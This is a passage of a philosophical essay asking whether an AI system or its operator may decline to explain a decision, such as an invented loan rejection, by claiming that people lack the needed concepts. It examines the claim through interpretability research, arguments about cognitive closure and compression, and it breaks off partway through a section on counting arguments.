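# Can an AI System Refuse to Explain Itself Because People Lack the Concepts?

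## What the refusal claims and how the argument runs

Explainable artificial intelligence studies how people can find out why an automated system reached a particular decision. It is needed because most current systems are neural networks, the kind of program behind language models and many scoring tools. A neural network computes its outputs from a very large set of numbers, its weights, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a body of data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know the weights and architecture of such a network exactly and can compute its output for any input, but still typically do not know how it performs its task.

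A decision might be hard to explain because it depended on something for which people have no concept. Suppose that a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans, and the network rejects a woman's application for money to replace the van she works from. When she asks why, the bank's system answers that people have no concept for the deciding factor, so no explanation is possible. Her income, debts and repayment record all went into the calculation, but according to the answer, neither these facts nor any combination of them that a person would recognise determined the decision.

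The example is invented. As of the end of November 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an AI system giving this answer unprompted, but people have offered something close to it on a system's behalf. According to The Independent's *ChatGPT creators try to use artificial intelligence to explain itself*, researchers at OpenAI had the language model GPT-4 write short explanations of individual neurons, the small computing units of a network, and tested the explanations by comparing simulated activity with the real activity. Most of the explanations did badly. The possible reasons given in the article include that a neuron's behaviour may be too complex to describe briefly and that the system may use concepts people cannot name. These are quite different problems, though the article does not separate them. The question is therefore about an answer that an AI system might give, or that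 its operators (the banks, hospitals and companies that run AI systems) might give for it. Operators may have their own reasons for preferring this answer to a disclosure.

### Explanation and its neighbours

A concept is a reusable unit of knowledge that groups cases together and helps to solve a task. This definition draws on *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of the chess program AlphaZero. In the paper's example, someone who understands what a beak is can use the concept to identify birds. The definition doesn't require that a concept have a name or that a human hold it. A machine concept is a distinction that a trained model draws and uses, whether or not people draw it too.

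An explanation is a true account of what produced a decision. A rule such as "reject anyone whose debts exceed half their income" might reproduce every decision in a sample of the bank's files and still describe a procedure that the network never ran. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish accounts that only match a model's outputs from faithful explanations, whose steps match the model's internal steps. They also hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts the listener starts with and what she wants to do with the explanation. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) makes the related point that someone can predict what a system will decide without having an account of why.

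A justification is a set of reasons that show a decision is right or acceptable, whatever produced it. For example, the bank might show that applicants the network rejects default far more often than those it accepts. That would be a fair argument for using the network, but the applicant would know no more about her own case than before.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model gets from input to output. Transparency is the degree to which an operator opens a system to inspection, for instance by publishing its weights, training data or documentation. A system can be transparent without being interpretable. A bank could publish every weight of its model without helping people understand it much better. The literature uses these terms loosely. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) recommends the word "interpretability" in place of "explainable AI"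 because the available methods are never purely explanatory.

### Four other refusals

The applicant could receive nearly the same message for reasons that have nothing to do with missing concepts. The simplest is that the bank knows the deciding factor and keeps it secret, perhaps to protect a commercial method or to stop applicants from gaming the score. The bank could fix this failure of transparency by disclosing the factor.

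Another possibility is that the component that writes the replies has no access to the computation that scored the application. An engineer with the right instruments might find that the deciding factor was the applicant's postcode. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this situation from the stronger case it focuses on. A model may represent a familiar concept that never appears in its text, and better access would reveal it. In the stronger case, the model's internal state is completely open and the model tries to report everything relevant, but people still have no concept equivalent to the distinction it makes internally.

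In a complexity gap, every concept is familiar, but the explanation is too long or intricate for anyone to follow. A possible example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026. Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, he released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians verified the steps the next day. Alpöge said he published no readable paper because the proof was too long. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first put its length at over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this figure was a joke and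 the real one was about 60,000. By 29 November, one team had compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, according to *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026).

So work can shrink a complexity gap, sometimes quickly. But the gap can also hide a concept people lack, because nobody can tell what ideas an argument contains until someone has managed to read it. Mathematicians are asking whether the Riemann proof contains such a concept. One precedent gives some reason to doubt it. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that when mathematicians took apart OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result, they found many familiar ideas that nobody had put together before.

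Finally, the operator may hold back because any short explanation would mislead. Suppose the score depended on forty ordinary facts about the applicant, and the weight of each depended on the others. "Your debts are too high" would then be false in her case, or would lead her to change something that makes no difference. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines "unexplainability", which fits this case, as the impossibility of an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some decisions of advanced systems would be unexplainable in this sense, and that people would not understand some of the explanations those systems could give. But most explanations that people accept from one another would fail a standard of 100% accuracy. The definition also doesn't require that people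 lack any concepts, so a decision based on forty ordinary facts could meet it even if it involved nothing new to a loan officer.

The refusal in the lending example is based on a different claim, that the explanation fails because the listener lacks a concept needed to understand it. If this claim of a conceptual gap is true, disclosure, better access and patience with long documents will not help on their own. But the applicant cannot tell from the message which of these situations she is in.

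### What people and machines can represent

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published a diagram in 2022 that several later papers reuse. It has two overlapping circles, one for what people can represent (H) and one for what a machine represents (M). The part of M outside H needs to be divided further into unfamiliar concepts, which people do not have yet but could learn, and alien concepts, which people could not learn or translate however much time, teaching and tools they had.

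| Region of the diagram | Who has the concept | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| People only (H − M) | People, but not the model | The applicant's good name among her customers, if nothing in the model tracks it |
| Shared (H ∩ M) | Both | Debt that is high relative to income |
| Machine only (M − H): unfamiliar | The model now, people after some learning | A pattern in the timing of payments that loan officers have missed but could learn from examples |
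| Machine only (M − H): alien | The model, and people never | Nobody could explain an instance; at most one could point to where in the network it sits |

The division comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who reserve "alien" for machine concepts that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. If their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds, which they conjecture but do not prove, no important concept is alien in this sense. Other writers use the word more broadly. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) applies it to AlphaZero chess concepts that four grandmasters later learned. Because people could learn them, those concepts are unfamiliar rather than alien under the stricter definition.

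Pierucci and colleagues draw the picture differently, with the human region inside the machine region. Their H covers only those representations of a given model that people can interpret, so it leaves out human concepts that the model lacks. They call the rest of M xeno-representations, meaning internal structures that the model uses and that have no adequate human counterpart. The nesting is mostly a choice of notation. More importantly, the definition leaves open whether people could acquire an adequate counterpart. Finding a xeno-representation would therefore show that people currently lack a concept for it, but not that they could never acquire one.

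The boundary of the overlap is also blurred. Hewitt and colleagues expect that careful inspection would reveal differences even between concepts that seem shared. They mention a single unit in an OpenAI network whose activity correlated reasonably well with sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text. Researchers named it the "sentiment neuron", but it probably differs from the human concept in systematic ways. Similarly, a network might have something like a loan officer's concept of a steady income, which gives the same result as the officer's for most applicants but not for this one. Concepts therefore match to varying degrees, and how close a match the applicant needs will depend on what she wants the explanation for.

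### The argument in numbered steps

With these terms in place, the reasoning behind the bank's answer runs as follows.

1. The decision turned on a distinction that the system draws.
2. No existing human concept matches that distinction.
3. People could not learn it.
4. No account that omits it would be both true and useful.

So nobody can give a true and useful explanation of the decision.

5. Where nobody can give such an explanation, nobody owes one.

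So nobody owes the applicant an explanation.

The argument is valid. If an account of the decision includes the distinction, the applicant cannot follow it, by premises 2 and 3, so it is of no use to her. If the account leaves the distinction out, premise 4 disqualifies it. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject a premise, and the premises require very different kinds of evidence.

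To get evidence for premise 1, researchers have to alter a structure inside the model and observe whether the decision changes. They can pick out the structure by its location, activity or effects without knowing what it means, which Pierucci and colleagues call "designation". The system's own message is much weaker evidence, at least until tests have shown that such self-reports are reliable.

To assess premise 2, researchers compare the model's internal distinctions with the concepts people already have. If they find no match, they may only have searched badly. The search can also be biased toward finding matches. Pierucci and colleagues complain that most methods start from a human label and look for its counterpart in the network, which makes those methods most likely to find familiar concepts. People can have a concept without a word for it. Russian speakers must choose between one word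 for lighter blue and another for darker blue, where English has just "blue", but English speakers can still grasp the difference.

Premise 3 is the most ambitious claim in the list. Teaching experiments bear on it most directly, along with philosophical and mathematical arguments about the limits of human understanding. A successful lesson refutes the premise for the concept taught, but a failed one shows only that this method did not work on these pupils. Nine years after the program AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Hewitt and colleagues wrote that the general concept behind the move was still not understood. That delay is poor evidence that people cannot understand it. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words for machine concepts, but they concede that existing words might describe any concept, if at cumbersome length. If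 that is right, every apparent conceptual gap is really a complexity gap, and the bank can say only that an explanation would take too long.

Premise 4 looks vulnerable. It depends on whether partial accounts help people, and cases from mathematics and medicine can help to settle that. Pierucci and colleagues note that even when a distinction has no human equivalent, a model could still report which inputs activate it, which other representations are close to it and what happens when someone manipulates it. The bank might truthfully tell the applicant that the network would have accepted her with the same income and two fewer late payments. She can act on this statement even though it leaves out the distinction. A defender of the premise could reply that the statement describes how the decision varies but not why, and that she may make mistakes if she generalises from it.

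Premise 5 is a claim about ethics and law, so no experiment can establish it. Its appeal comes from the old principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. In support of the premise, Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems* that rejecting AI solutions in advance because people cannot thoroughly understand them would waste much of what these systems can do. Their example is again AlphaGo's 37th move, which was unintelligible at first but ingenious in retrospect. But the bank's decision, unlike a move in a board game, deprives someone of a van. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* notes that the law already requires an attempt at explanation before certain high-risk systems are deployed. The impossibility may also be partly the bank's own doing, since it could have chosen a simpler scoring method whose decisions its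 staff can explain.

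## Philosophical arguments for and against concepts beyond human reach

Premise 3 of the bank's argument is that people could not learn the distinction behind the decision. Philosophers debated whether anything lies beyond human understanding long before banks used neural networks. They were writing about consciousness, alien languages and the limits of what children and monkeys can understand, so an argument that works for one of those subjects may not apply to a distinction inside a trained model.

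### The case for closed minds

Thomas Nagel argues in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there may be things people could never conceive. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, distinguishes these from things that are only unfamiliar. Someone who has never come across snow may be unable to think of snow falling, but she could learn to if somebody showed her. Nagel means things people could not conceive whatever anyone showed them, unless their minds improved so dramatically that they no longer counted as minds of the present human kind.

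1. Someone with a permanent mental age of nine cannot understand certain truths that other adults can, such as Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism.
2. Those truths hold whether or not anyone understands them.
3. There could be beings whose minds exceed an ordinary adult's by as much as an ordinary adult's exceeds a nine-year-old's.
4. Those beings might understand truths that no ordinary adult could ever grasp.
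5. The truths might hold even if no such beings existed.

Nagel also imagines a world inhabited only by permanent nine-year-olds, one of whom suspects there are facts none of them could discover. The child would be right, though he couldn't give an example.

The comparison with a nine-year-old works only if the child is limited by his mind and not by his schooling. A reader who wrote to the website AskPhilosophers doubted that, since nine-year-olds are very clever and perhaps just haven't had the time and information to learn Maxwell's equations. The reader asked what would happen if someone kept a nine-year-old's brain forever and went on learning. Nobody has run that experiment, and studying ordinary children can't answer the question because their brains mature while they learn.

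Jerry Fodor reaches a similar conclusion in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) without relying on the example of the child. He calls a mind epistemically bounded if its own structure limits which truths it can come to believe. Any mind that learns must have some structure, because otherwise it would have no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another. But a structure that leads a mind towards some ideas leads it away from others and may rule them out. So it would be surprising if human minds, or any others, had no bounds. Noam Chomsky, who holds a similar view, gives the example of a rat that can learn many mazes but, however much it practises, can't learn one in which it has to turn at every prime-numbered junction.

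Fodor's reasoning applies to machines as well. A neural network also has a structure that makes some patterns easier for it to learn than others. If people and networks are both limited in the concepts they can form, a network might have concepts that people can't form, or people might be able to form all of the network's concepts. The argument gives good grounds for thinking that human concepts have a limit, but it doesn't show that any particular model has concepts beyond that limit.

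### Cognitive closure

McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) is the best-known attempt to show that one particular thing is beyond human reach. In it, he introduced the term "cognitive closure", defining a type of mind as closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real. He also distinguishes relative closure, where some other kind of mind could solve the problem, from absolute closure, where no possible mind could. Elementary arithmetic is only relatively closed to armadillos, because people can do it.

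McGinn then argues that people are closed to whatever explains how the brain produces consciousness.

1. Some natural property of the brain must explain consciousness, since the alternative is a miracle.
2. Introspection, a person's awareness of her own thoughts and feelings, gives her access to conscious states but not to the way they depend on the brain.
3. Perception of the brain presents things arranged in space, and no spatial property seems able to explain consciousness.
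4. People can also infer things they don't perceive, as they did with molecules. But inference from physical data leads only to the properties needed to explain those data, and consciousness is not among the data.
5. People have no other way of forming a concept of the property, so they will never grasp it.

The argument depends largely on steps 3 and 5, which both rest heavily on what seems conceivable to McGinn. He invites readers to imagine any perceptible feature of the brain that would remove the mystery and predicts that they will fail. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, says that the closure thesis expresses an intuition rather than a proper argument, as McGinn himself acknowledges, and that it fits badly with intellectual history. For example, McGinn cites John Locke, who believed in the seventeenth century that the true science of matter would remain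 forever beyond people, and concedes that Locke now looks wrong. He also concedes that a long record of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". AlphaGo's move 37 is likewise suggestive but not conclusive evidence of concepts beyond human reach.

A theory can also be baffling without being beyond human reach. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), a reply to McGinn, makes this distinction in its title. Physicists, for example, can state quantum mechanics, calculate with it and teach it, though many of them say it never comes to feel natural. If a loan officer found the network's deciding factor just as strange but could learn to apply it, premise 3 would be false.

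Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, very little follows for the bank. He thinks people can't see how the brain produces consciousness because they know consciousness through introspection and the brain through perception, and neither shows the link. The network's distinctions aren't split in this way, because it computes them from payment records and other data that people can read, using arithmetic that people can inspect. McGinn also says that mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on perception or introspection, so a mind that thought about the brain as people think about numbers might solve the problem. A neural network is already a mathematical object, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi emphasise, and people can think about it as one.

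McGinn also uses Nagel's example of bats, which find their way by echo. He argues that people cannot form a concept of the bat's experience because they have no experience of that type. But a biologist can still find out what a bat detects and how it uses the information. That kind of knowledge would be enough for the applicant, who needs to know what the credit model responded to but doesn't need to know what, if anything, it is like to be one.

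McGinn says that people couldn't grasp a theory too large for the finite capacities of human minds. But he thinks the obstacle to understanding consciousness is a conceptual gap, not a complexity gap. The missing theory may be quite simple, and a large increase in general intelligence wouldn't help anyone find it. A network with billions of weights is much more likely to present the opposite problem, where people have the necessary concepts but the explanation is too large to grasp.

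### Understanding the question and understanding the answer

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett replies to McGinn that electrons don't baffle monkeys, because monkeys understand neither the questions about electrons nor the answers, whereas people can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness. He also draws on Chomsky, who thinks there are mysteries that people can never solve but holds that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. Dennett argues that the best short statement of the solution to such a mystery is among all the possible books in English. Each sentence in that book would be grammatical and readable, so he asks why people couldn't understand the book.

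McGinn's paper already contains an answer to the point about questions. He describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It might notice that the pressure of a gas at constant volume rises with temperature, and wonder why. But it could never arrive at the explanation, because it couldn't form the idea of a molecule. So being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand the answer. The applicant can ask why the bank turned her down, but that alone doesn't show that she could follow the reason.

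An example of Edward's shows a different weakness in the argument from language. A child who knows how to play chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The others tell the child that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves. They explain how and demonstrate it on the board, but the child doesn't understand, and tests suggest that he never will, except in simpler positions. Yet he knows what a king, a move and checkmate are. He has every concept that the explanation uses and understands each part of it, but he can't grasp all the parts together.

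Dennett's ideal book might leave its human readers in the same position. That would be a limit on human understanding, but not the one premise 3 describes. The child has a complexity gap, and it would be false to tell him he lacks the concept. Nagel's comparison with children doesn't separate the two limits, because real children fail to follow adults for both reasons. The comparison is therefore better evidence that some truths are beyond people than that some *concepts* are.

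### What an untranslatable concept would be

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson questions whether the idea of a wholly foreign set of concepts makes sense. A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a system of categories through which someone organises experience. Davidson proposes that people share a scheme if their languages can be translated into each other, so people with a completely different scheme would speak a language of which no significant part could be translated. He then asks what would justify calling it a language at all.

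To treat sounds as speech, a listener has to attribute beliefs and intentions to the speaker, and it is hard to attribute detailed beliefs to someone whose words she can't translate. Relying on an intermediary to translate doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that people can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and that a Saturnian claims to be translating Plutonian. People know what the Saturnian is claiming only by translating it, and they would have reason to wonder whether their translation was correct.

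Davidson also considers defining a foreign scheme as one that is largely true but untranslatable. His objection relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a theory of truth for a language must specify when each of the language's sentences is true. For German, the theory must include the statement that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and the second half of that statement translates the German sentence. Davidson concludes that people cannot understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation, so they cannot make sense of a scheme that is "true but untranslatable".

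If Davidson is right, nobody could coherently claim that all of a model's concepts are alien. But the bank makes a much smaller claim, about a single distinction. Davidson accepts that one language may have a simple word for a group of things that another language has no word or even phrase for. People can make sense of such a gap because they can translate the language around it. The bank's network seems to be a similar case. People know what its inputs stand for and what "accept" and "reject" mean, and much of its behaviour may match ordinary ideas about debt and income, so they could notice a single distinction they couldn't translate.

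Davidson does not think that partial failures of translation rescue the idea of different schemes, however. An interpreter has to assume that a speaker is right about most things, or she can't begin to work out what his words mean. If a friend watches a ketch (a type of two-masted sailing boat) go by and calls it a yawl, he may have misidentified the boat or he may use the word "yawl" differently, and no general principle settles which. The same question arises when a network's classifications of whose income is steady match those of loan officers in all but a few cases. The network may have a slightly different concept, or it may have the officers' concept and misapply it. An operator who says "the system has a concept that people lack" has chosen the more flattering description, and would need to show why "the system is wrong about these applicants" doesn't fit equally well.

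There are two reasons not to rely heavily on Davidson's argument. First, *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes*, a set of teaching notes, suggests that he confuses having reason to believe that a community speaks a language with the community actually speaking one. A language that nobody could recognise might still exist. Second, his argument concerns speakers, but the distinction in the bank's network is not a sentence that anyone utters. Researchers can designate it by its effect on decisions before translating anything, whereas Davidson's interpreter has no comparable method.

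Nagel regards Davidson as denying that anything could lie beyond human thought. Edward thinks this is a misreading and uses the chess example to show why. Davidson can hold that every truth is expressible in any human language while allowing that people would fail to understand some of the sentences. On that reading, even if Davidson is entirely right, he rules out only untranslatable concepts, and the applicant might still receive a good translation that she couldn't follow.

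### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can come to understand anything that any being could explain. He models this idea on a result in the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that can imitate any other machine of the same general type, given the right program and enough time and memory. Deutsch argues that another intelligence could have more speed or memory than people, but that people can make up the difference with computers. If it could understand kinds of things that people never could, even with such help, he thinks part of the world would have to be inexplicable. He compares that claim to an appeal to the supernatural.

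McGinn would reject the comparison. He thinks the theory linking brain and consciousness is no more miraculous than the one linking the liver and bile, but that people happen to be unable to reach it. An explanation can exist even if some minds cannot understand it, so Deutsch needs an independent reason for thinking that humans can explain everything that can be explained.

Turing's result does not prove that people can understand every computation. A clerk with a pencil and unlimited paper and time could carry out every multiplication in the bank's network and arrive at the same rejection, yet understand the reason for it no better than the applicant does. Deutsch knows that imitating a process is different from understanding it, and he credits people with a further ability to create new explanations. But nobody has proved that this ability is universal in the way that Turing's machine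 is.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply Deutsch's idea to neural networks. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that such networks have few or no important alien concepts. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence whose knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak version is that people can understand most of the important behaviour, where "most" might refer to the share of the variation in a model's behaviour that an explanation accounts for.

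The strong principle contradicts premise 3 for any important distinction inside the class. The weak principle doesn't, because even if people could understand what lay behind 95 of every 100 decisions the network made, the applicant's might be one of the other five. The weak principle could satisfy a regulator who wants to know how the network generally behaves, but not an applicant who wants to know about her own case.

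Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for the truth of either version of the principle, and they invite others to make it precise and then prove or refute it. They do argue that research on the inner workings of neural networks would face insurmountable obstacles if the weak version were false. This explains why researchers would like the weak version to be true, but it isn't evidence for it.

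They also leave "explanatory complexity class" undefined. If the class contains exactly those intelligences that people can explain, the principle is true by definition and implies nothing about the bank's network. If the class has some independent boundary, such as a limit on memory or on the number of steps in a computation, the principle is a substantial claim, and someone would have to show that the network falls within the boundary and that human understanding reaches that far. Until the term is defined, neither the bank nor its critics can use the principle to settle a case.

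### Time, memory and help

Turing's machine has as much time and memory as it needs, but people do not. Someone who read one weight per second without sleeping would need about 32 years to read a billion weights, and about 32,000 years to read a trillion. Reading the weights is not the same as understanding the network, though. A good explanation would be far shorter than the list of weights, because it would use regularities in what the network does. Counting arguments address the mathematical question of whether a short explanation always exists.

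Universality therefore survives these limits only as a claim about what people could understand if they had long enough. Strong Explanatory Optimism is also a claim of this kind, since it assumes sufficient time, good concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. Premise 3 also concerns what people could learn with unlimited time and teaching, so a proof of universality would refute it. The bank could then say instead that nobody could learn the distinction in a lifetime. That might be true, and it would make almost no difference to the woman who needs a van. But it would be a different claim, because better notation, teaching or summaries might cut a thousand years of work to a month, but they would not help a mind that could not form the concept.

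Most difficult human knowledge already depends on other people or tools. No single engineer could explain every part of an airliner, and scientists need instruments to detect ultraviolet light, which they can't see. McGinn allows for this when he says that no species can perceive every property of things, at least without instruments. Andy Clark and David Chalmers go further in *The Extended Mind* (1998), arguing that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if he relies on it in the right way. If understanding that depends on colleagues, notes or instruments doesn't count, then people don't understand airliners.

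But some kinds of help replace understanding. Suppose the bank gave its loan officers a device that lit up whenever the network's distinction applied to an applicant. They could sort files perfectly with it and still have no idea what they were sorting by. Scientists, by contrast, know how ultraviolet light relates to visible light and can predict what it will do where they have no detector. So a reasonable test is whether people can use the distinction in new cases and reason from it without the model applying it for them.

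A group might pass this test even if none of its members could alone. One analyst might understand how the network handles payment dates, another how it combines them with the type of loan, and together they might predict its decisions and find its mistakes. This seems to count as human understanding for the purpose of checking the network. It would also refute the claim that people cannot learn the distinction, unless "people" means each person separately. It is less satisfactory for the applicant, who would have to take the group's word for it.

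Enough help can also change who is being helped. In Edward's reading of Nagel, a person whose mind improved enough to grasp the inconceivable would no longer be one of "us". A notebook presumably doesn't have this effect, but a device that did much of a person's thinking might. Whether premise 3 is true could then depend on how much help a person can have and still count as human in the relevant sense, and Nagel gives no exact criterion for this.

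### Whether a machine's state has a content to translate

The arguments so far concern whether people could grasp what the network's internal state is about, and they rest on the assumption that it is about something. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever question how anyone would know that. They begin with a case much like the bank's, in which a program called SmartCredit produces a score and a loan officer takes it to mean that the applicant is a high risk. They ask what makes the score mean that, or mean anything.

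Their answer draws on externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as where the word came from and how a community uses it. Hilary Putnam, who helped develop the view, admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because other people in his community could tell them apart. Cappelen and Dever think philosophers have tailored these theories too closely to human beings, and that more general versions would apply to machines. What a network's state is about might then depend on its training and the purpose it serves, not only on what an engineer finds by examining the weights.

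On this view, if engineers examine the network and can't tell what the deciding state is about, the bank can't conclude that people are unable to put its content into words. The words might even be ordinary ones, such as "likely to default". But externalism also implies that a person can state a content without understanding it, as Putnam's elms show. The applicant could learn that the state means "high risk" and still not know why the network put her in that group.

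A sceptic could reply that the state is just a step in a calculation and isn't about anything. The bank's answer would then be misleading in a new way, because citing a factor for which people have no concept implies that there is something for such a concept to describe. The sceptic could still accept premise 1, because a model could draw a distinction and use it without its states having meanings in the philosopher's sense.

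It is hard to tell whether a pattern of activity in a model represents something people have no concept for or represents nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out three conditions for saying that a pattern represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible to make the pattern misrepresent the property. All three are reasonable, but they require researchers to name a property before they can test for it. If the model tracked something people had no concept for, researchers could not name it and so could not run the test. They could still show that the pattern affected the model's decision, but not what it represented.

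### From possible limits to a particular concept

In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), Nagel distinguishes truths that are beyond people because of the intrinsic limits of their minds from truths that are beyond them only at their present stage of intellectual development. The bank's answer blurs this distinction. *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem*, another discussion of McGinn, notes that culture and history may also restrict the concepts people have available. An educated Roman had no concept of a gene, but a Roman child brought up today could learn it at school, so the Romans' lack of the concept did not mean that people were unable to acquire it.

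Argument alone can establish that these are different claims and that evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other, but it can't show which concepts a given model has. McGinn tried to establish closure for a single property, so he had to argue that every way people might come to grasp it was blocked. He could do this because he had a definite idea of what the property had to explain. The bank would have to do the same for its deciding factor, but "whatever made the network reject this application" is far too vague a description to show that every way of learning the factor is blocked. To describe it more fully, somebody would have to study the network, and they might then learn the concept that people supposedly cannot have.

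## What counting and complexity results prove about explanation

Counting might make it unnecessary to study the bank's deciding factor in detail. If there are more things to explain than explanations short enough to read, some things must lack one, and a mathematician can prove this without knowing what those things are.

### Unexplainability and incomprehensibility

Yampolskiy makes two claims about advanced systems. The first, unexplainability, is that some of their decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that no human could completely understand any accurate explanation of some of their decisions. He means a superintelligent system working in new and unrestricted domains, and he concedes that people can fully explain a program that plays noughts and crosses.

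His example of unexplainability is close to the bank's case. A neural network decides on mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. The applicant learns nothing useful if the lender reports all hundred along with the network's weights, but an explanation that gives only the one or two facts that mattered most is inaccurate, because the others also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

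Yampolskiy's argument for incomprehensibility relies mostly on the limits of human minds. People hold about seven items in short-term memory, and he says nobody has ever scored as high as 250 on an IQ test, so a concept that required a higher score would be out of reach. But an IQ score ranks a person against other people, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a concept to require one. He also points out that simple kinds of computing machine can't recognise some patterns that more powerful kinds can. Premise 3 says people could not learn the distinction even with unlimited time. The comparison would support this if people were a weaker kind of machine than the AI system. But Yampolskiy says people are weaker only in practice and would belong to the same class if they had infinite time, so the comparison doesn't support the premise.

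Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof within a given consistent system of axioms. He treats decisions as statements and explanations as proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But the statement that the network rejected this application can be proved by the record of the arithmetic the network performed. The result of any computation that finishes can be proved the same way. At most, Gödel's theorem could affect a proof that rejecting her was the right decision, which would be a justification rather than an explanation.

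### The compression argument

Yampolskiy's main mathematical argument compares explaining a decision to compressing a file.

1. A decision follows entirely from the input and the model.
2. So the model and the input, written out as one long string of digits, give a complete account of it.
3. A useful explanation has to be shorter than this string but keep everything relevant to the decision.
4. It would therefore be a lossless compression of the string, like a zip file from which a computer can restore the original exactly.
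5. No method can losslessly compress every string. For example, there are 1,048,576 strings of 20 binary digits but only 1,048,575 shorter strings, so at least one of the 20-digit strings has no shorter version of its own.
6. So for some decisions, any text shorter than the full account drops something.

Step 5 is a theorem. In fact, no method can shorten more than about one string in 500 by ten digits or more. But these results are about strings in general and don't show which ones are incompressible. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, for example, compress to a single sentence. Yampolskiy considers whether a system could stick to decisions that it knows are compressible, and replies that it then wouldn't be making the best decisions. This assumes that the best decision is sometimes incompressible, which is what he needed to show.

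Step 2 also overstates how large the full account has to be. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, restates the argument using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a given function. Suppose an explanation is a simpler program that predicts the model's output. If it matched the model on every possible input, the two would compute the same function, so the model would be no more complex than its explanation. Rao concludes that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input.

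This theorem concerns the complexity of the function, not of the network that computes it. A network with a billion weights might have learned only to reject anyone whose debts exceed half their income. One sentence would predict its output perfectly, whether or not that sentence faithfully explained the network. The theorem also guarantees only a single disagreement, which might involve an applicant who will never exist.

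### Counting rules and texts

Even a few yes/no questions can allow more decision rules than short texts can describe. Suppose the bank asks eleven questions. There are 2,048 possible sets of answers, and a decision rule accepts or rejects each one, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible rules, or about 10⁶¹⁶. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are only 10⁴⁰⁰ texts of 100 words, including gibberish. So at most one rule in 10²¹⁶ can have its own description of that length. With ten questions, there are only about 10³⁰⁸ rules, so there are enough texts for all of them.

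| Yes/no questions | Possible rules | Words per text before every rule can have its own |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 10³⁰⁸ | 78 |
| 11 | About 10⁶¹⁶ | 155 |
| 20 | A number with about 316,000 digits | About 79,000 |
| 40 | A number with about 331 billion digits | About 83 billion |

Someone could write out any of these rules in familiar words by listing every possible set of answers and marking each one "accept" or "reject". A loan officer already has every concept in that list. The obstacle is the length of the explanation, so this is a complexity gap.

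Learning new concepts would barely reduce the shortage of descriptions. Adding one word to the vocabulary increases the number of 100-word texts by about 1%, and even with twice the vocabulary, at most one rule in 10¹⁸⁶ could have its own description. People could coin a word for a particular rule, as Hewitt and colleagues propose to do for machine concepts, but they would have to learn the rule to learn the word.

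Rao makes this more precise with a standard theorem. The shortest descriptions of a function in two programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the length of a program that translates between the languages. So if the bank's rule were short when stated in the network's own distinctions, it would also have a description in human terms, longer by at most roughly the length of a dictionary that translates those distinctions. The dictionary might be enormous, though, and someone who followed it mechanically would understand no more than a clerk who did the network's multiplications by hand.

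### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues extend the count to infinite sets. A network's internal state at a given moment is a list of numbers, one for the activity of each unit. They define a property as any set of states, such as all those in which a particular unit is above 0.5. In the usual mathematical idealisation, the numbers have infinitely many decimal places, so there are infinitely many states.

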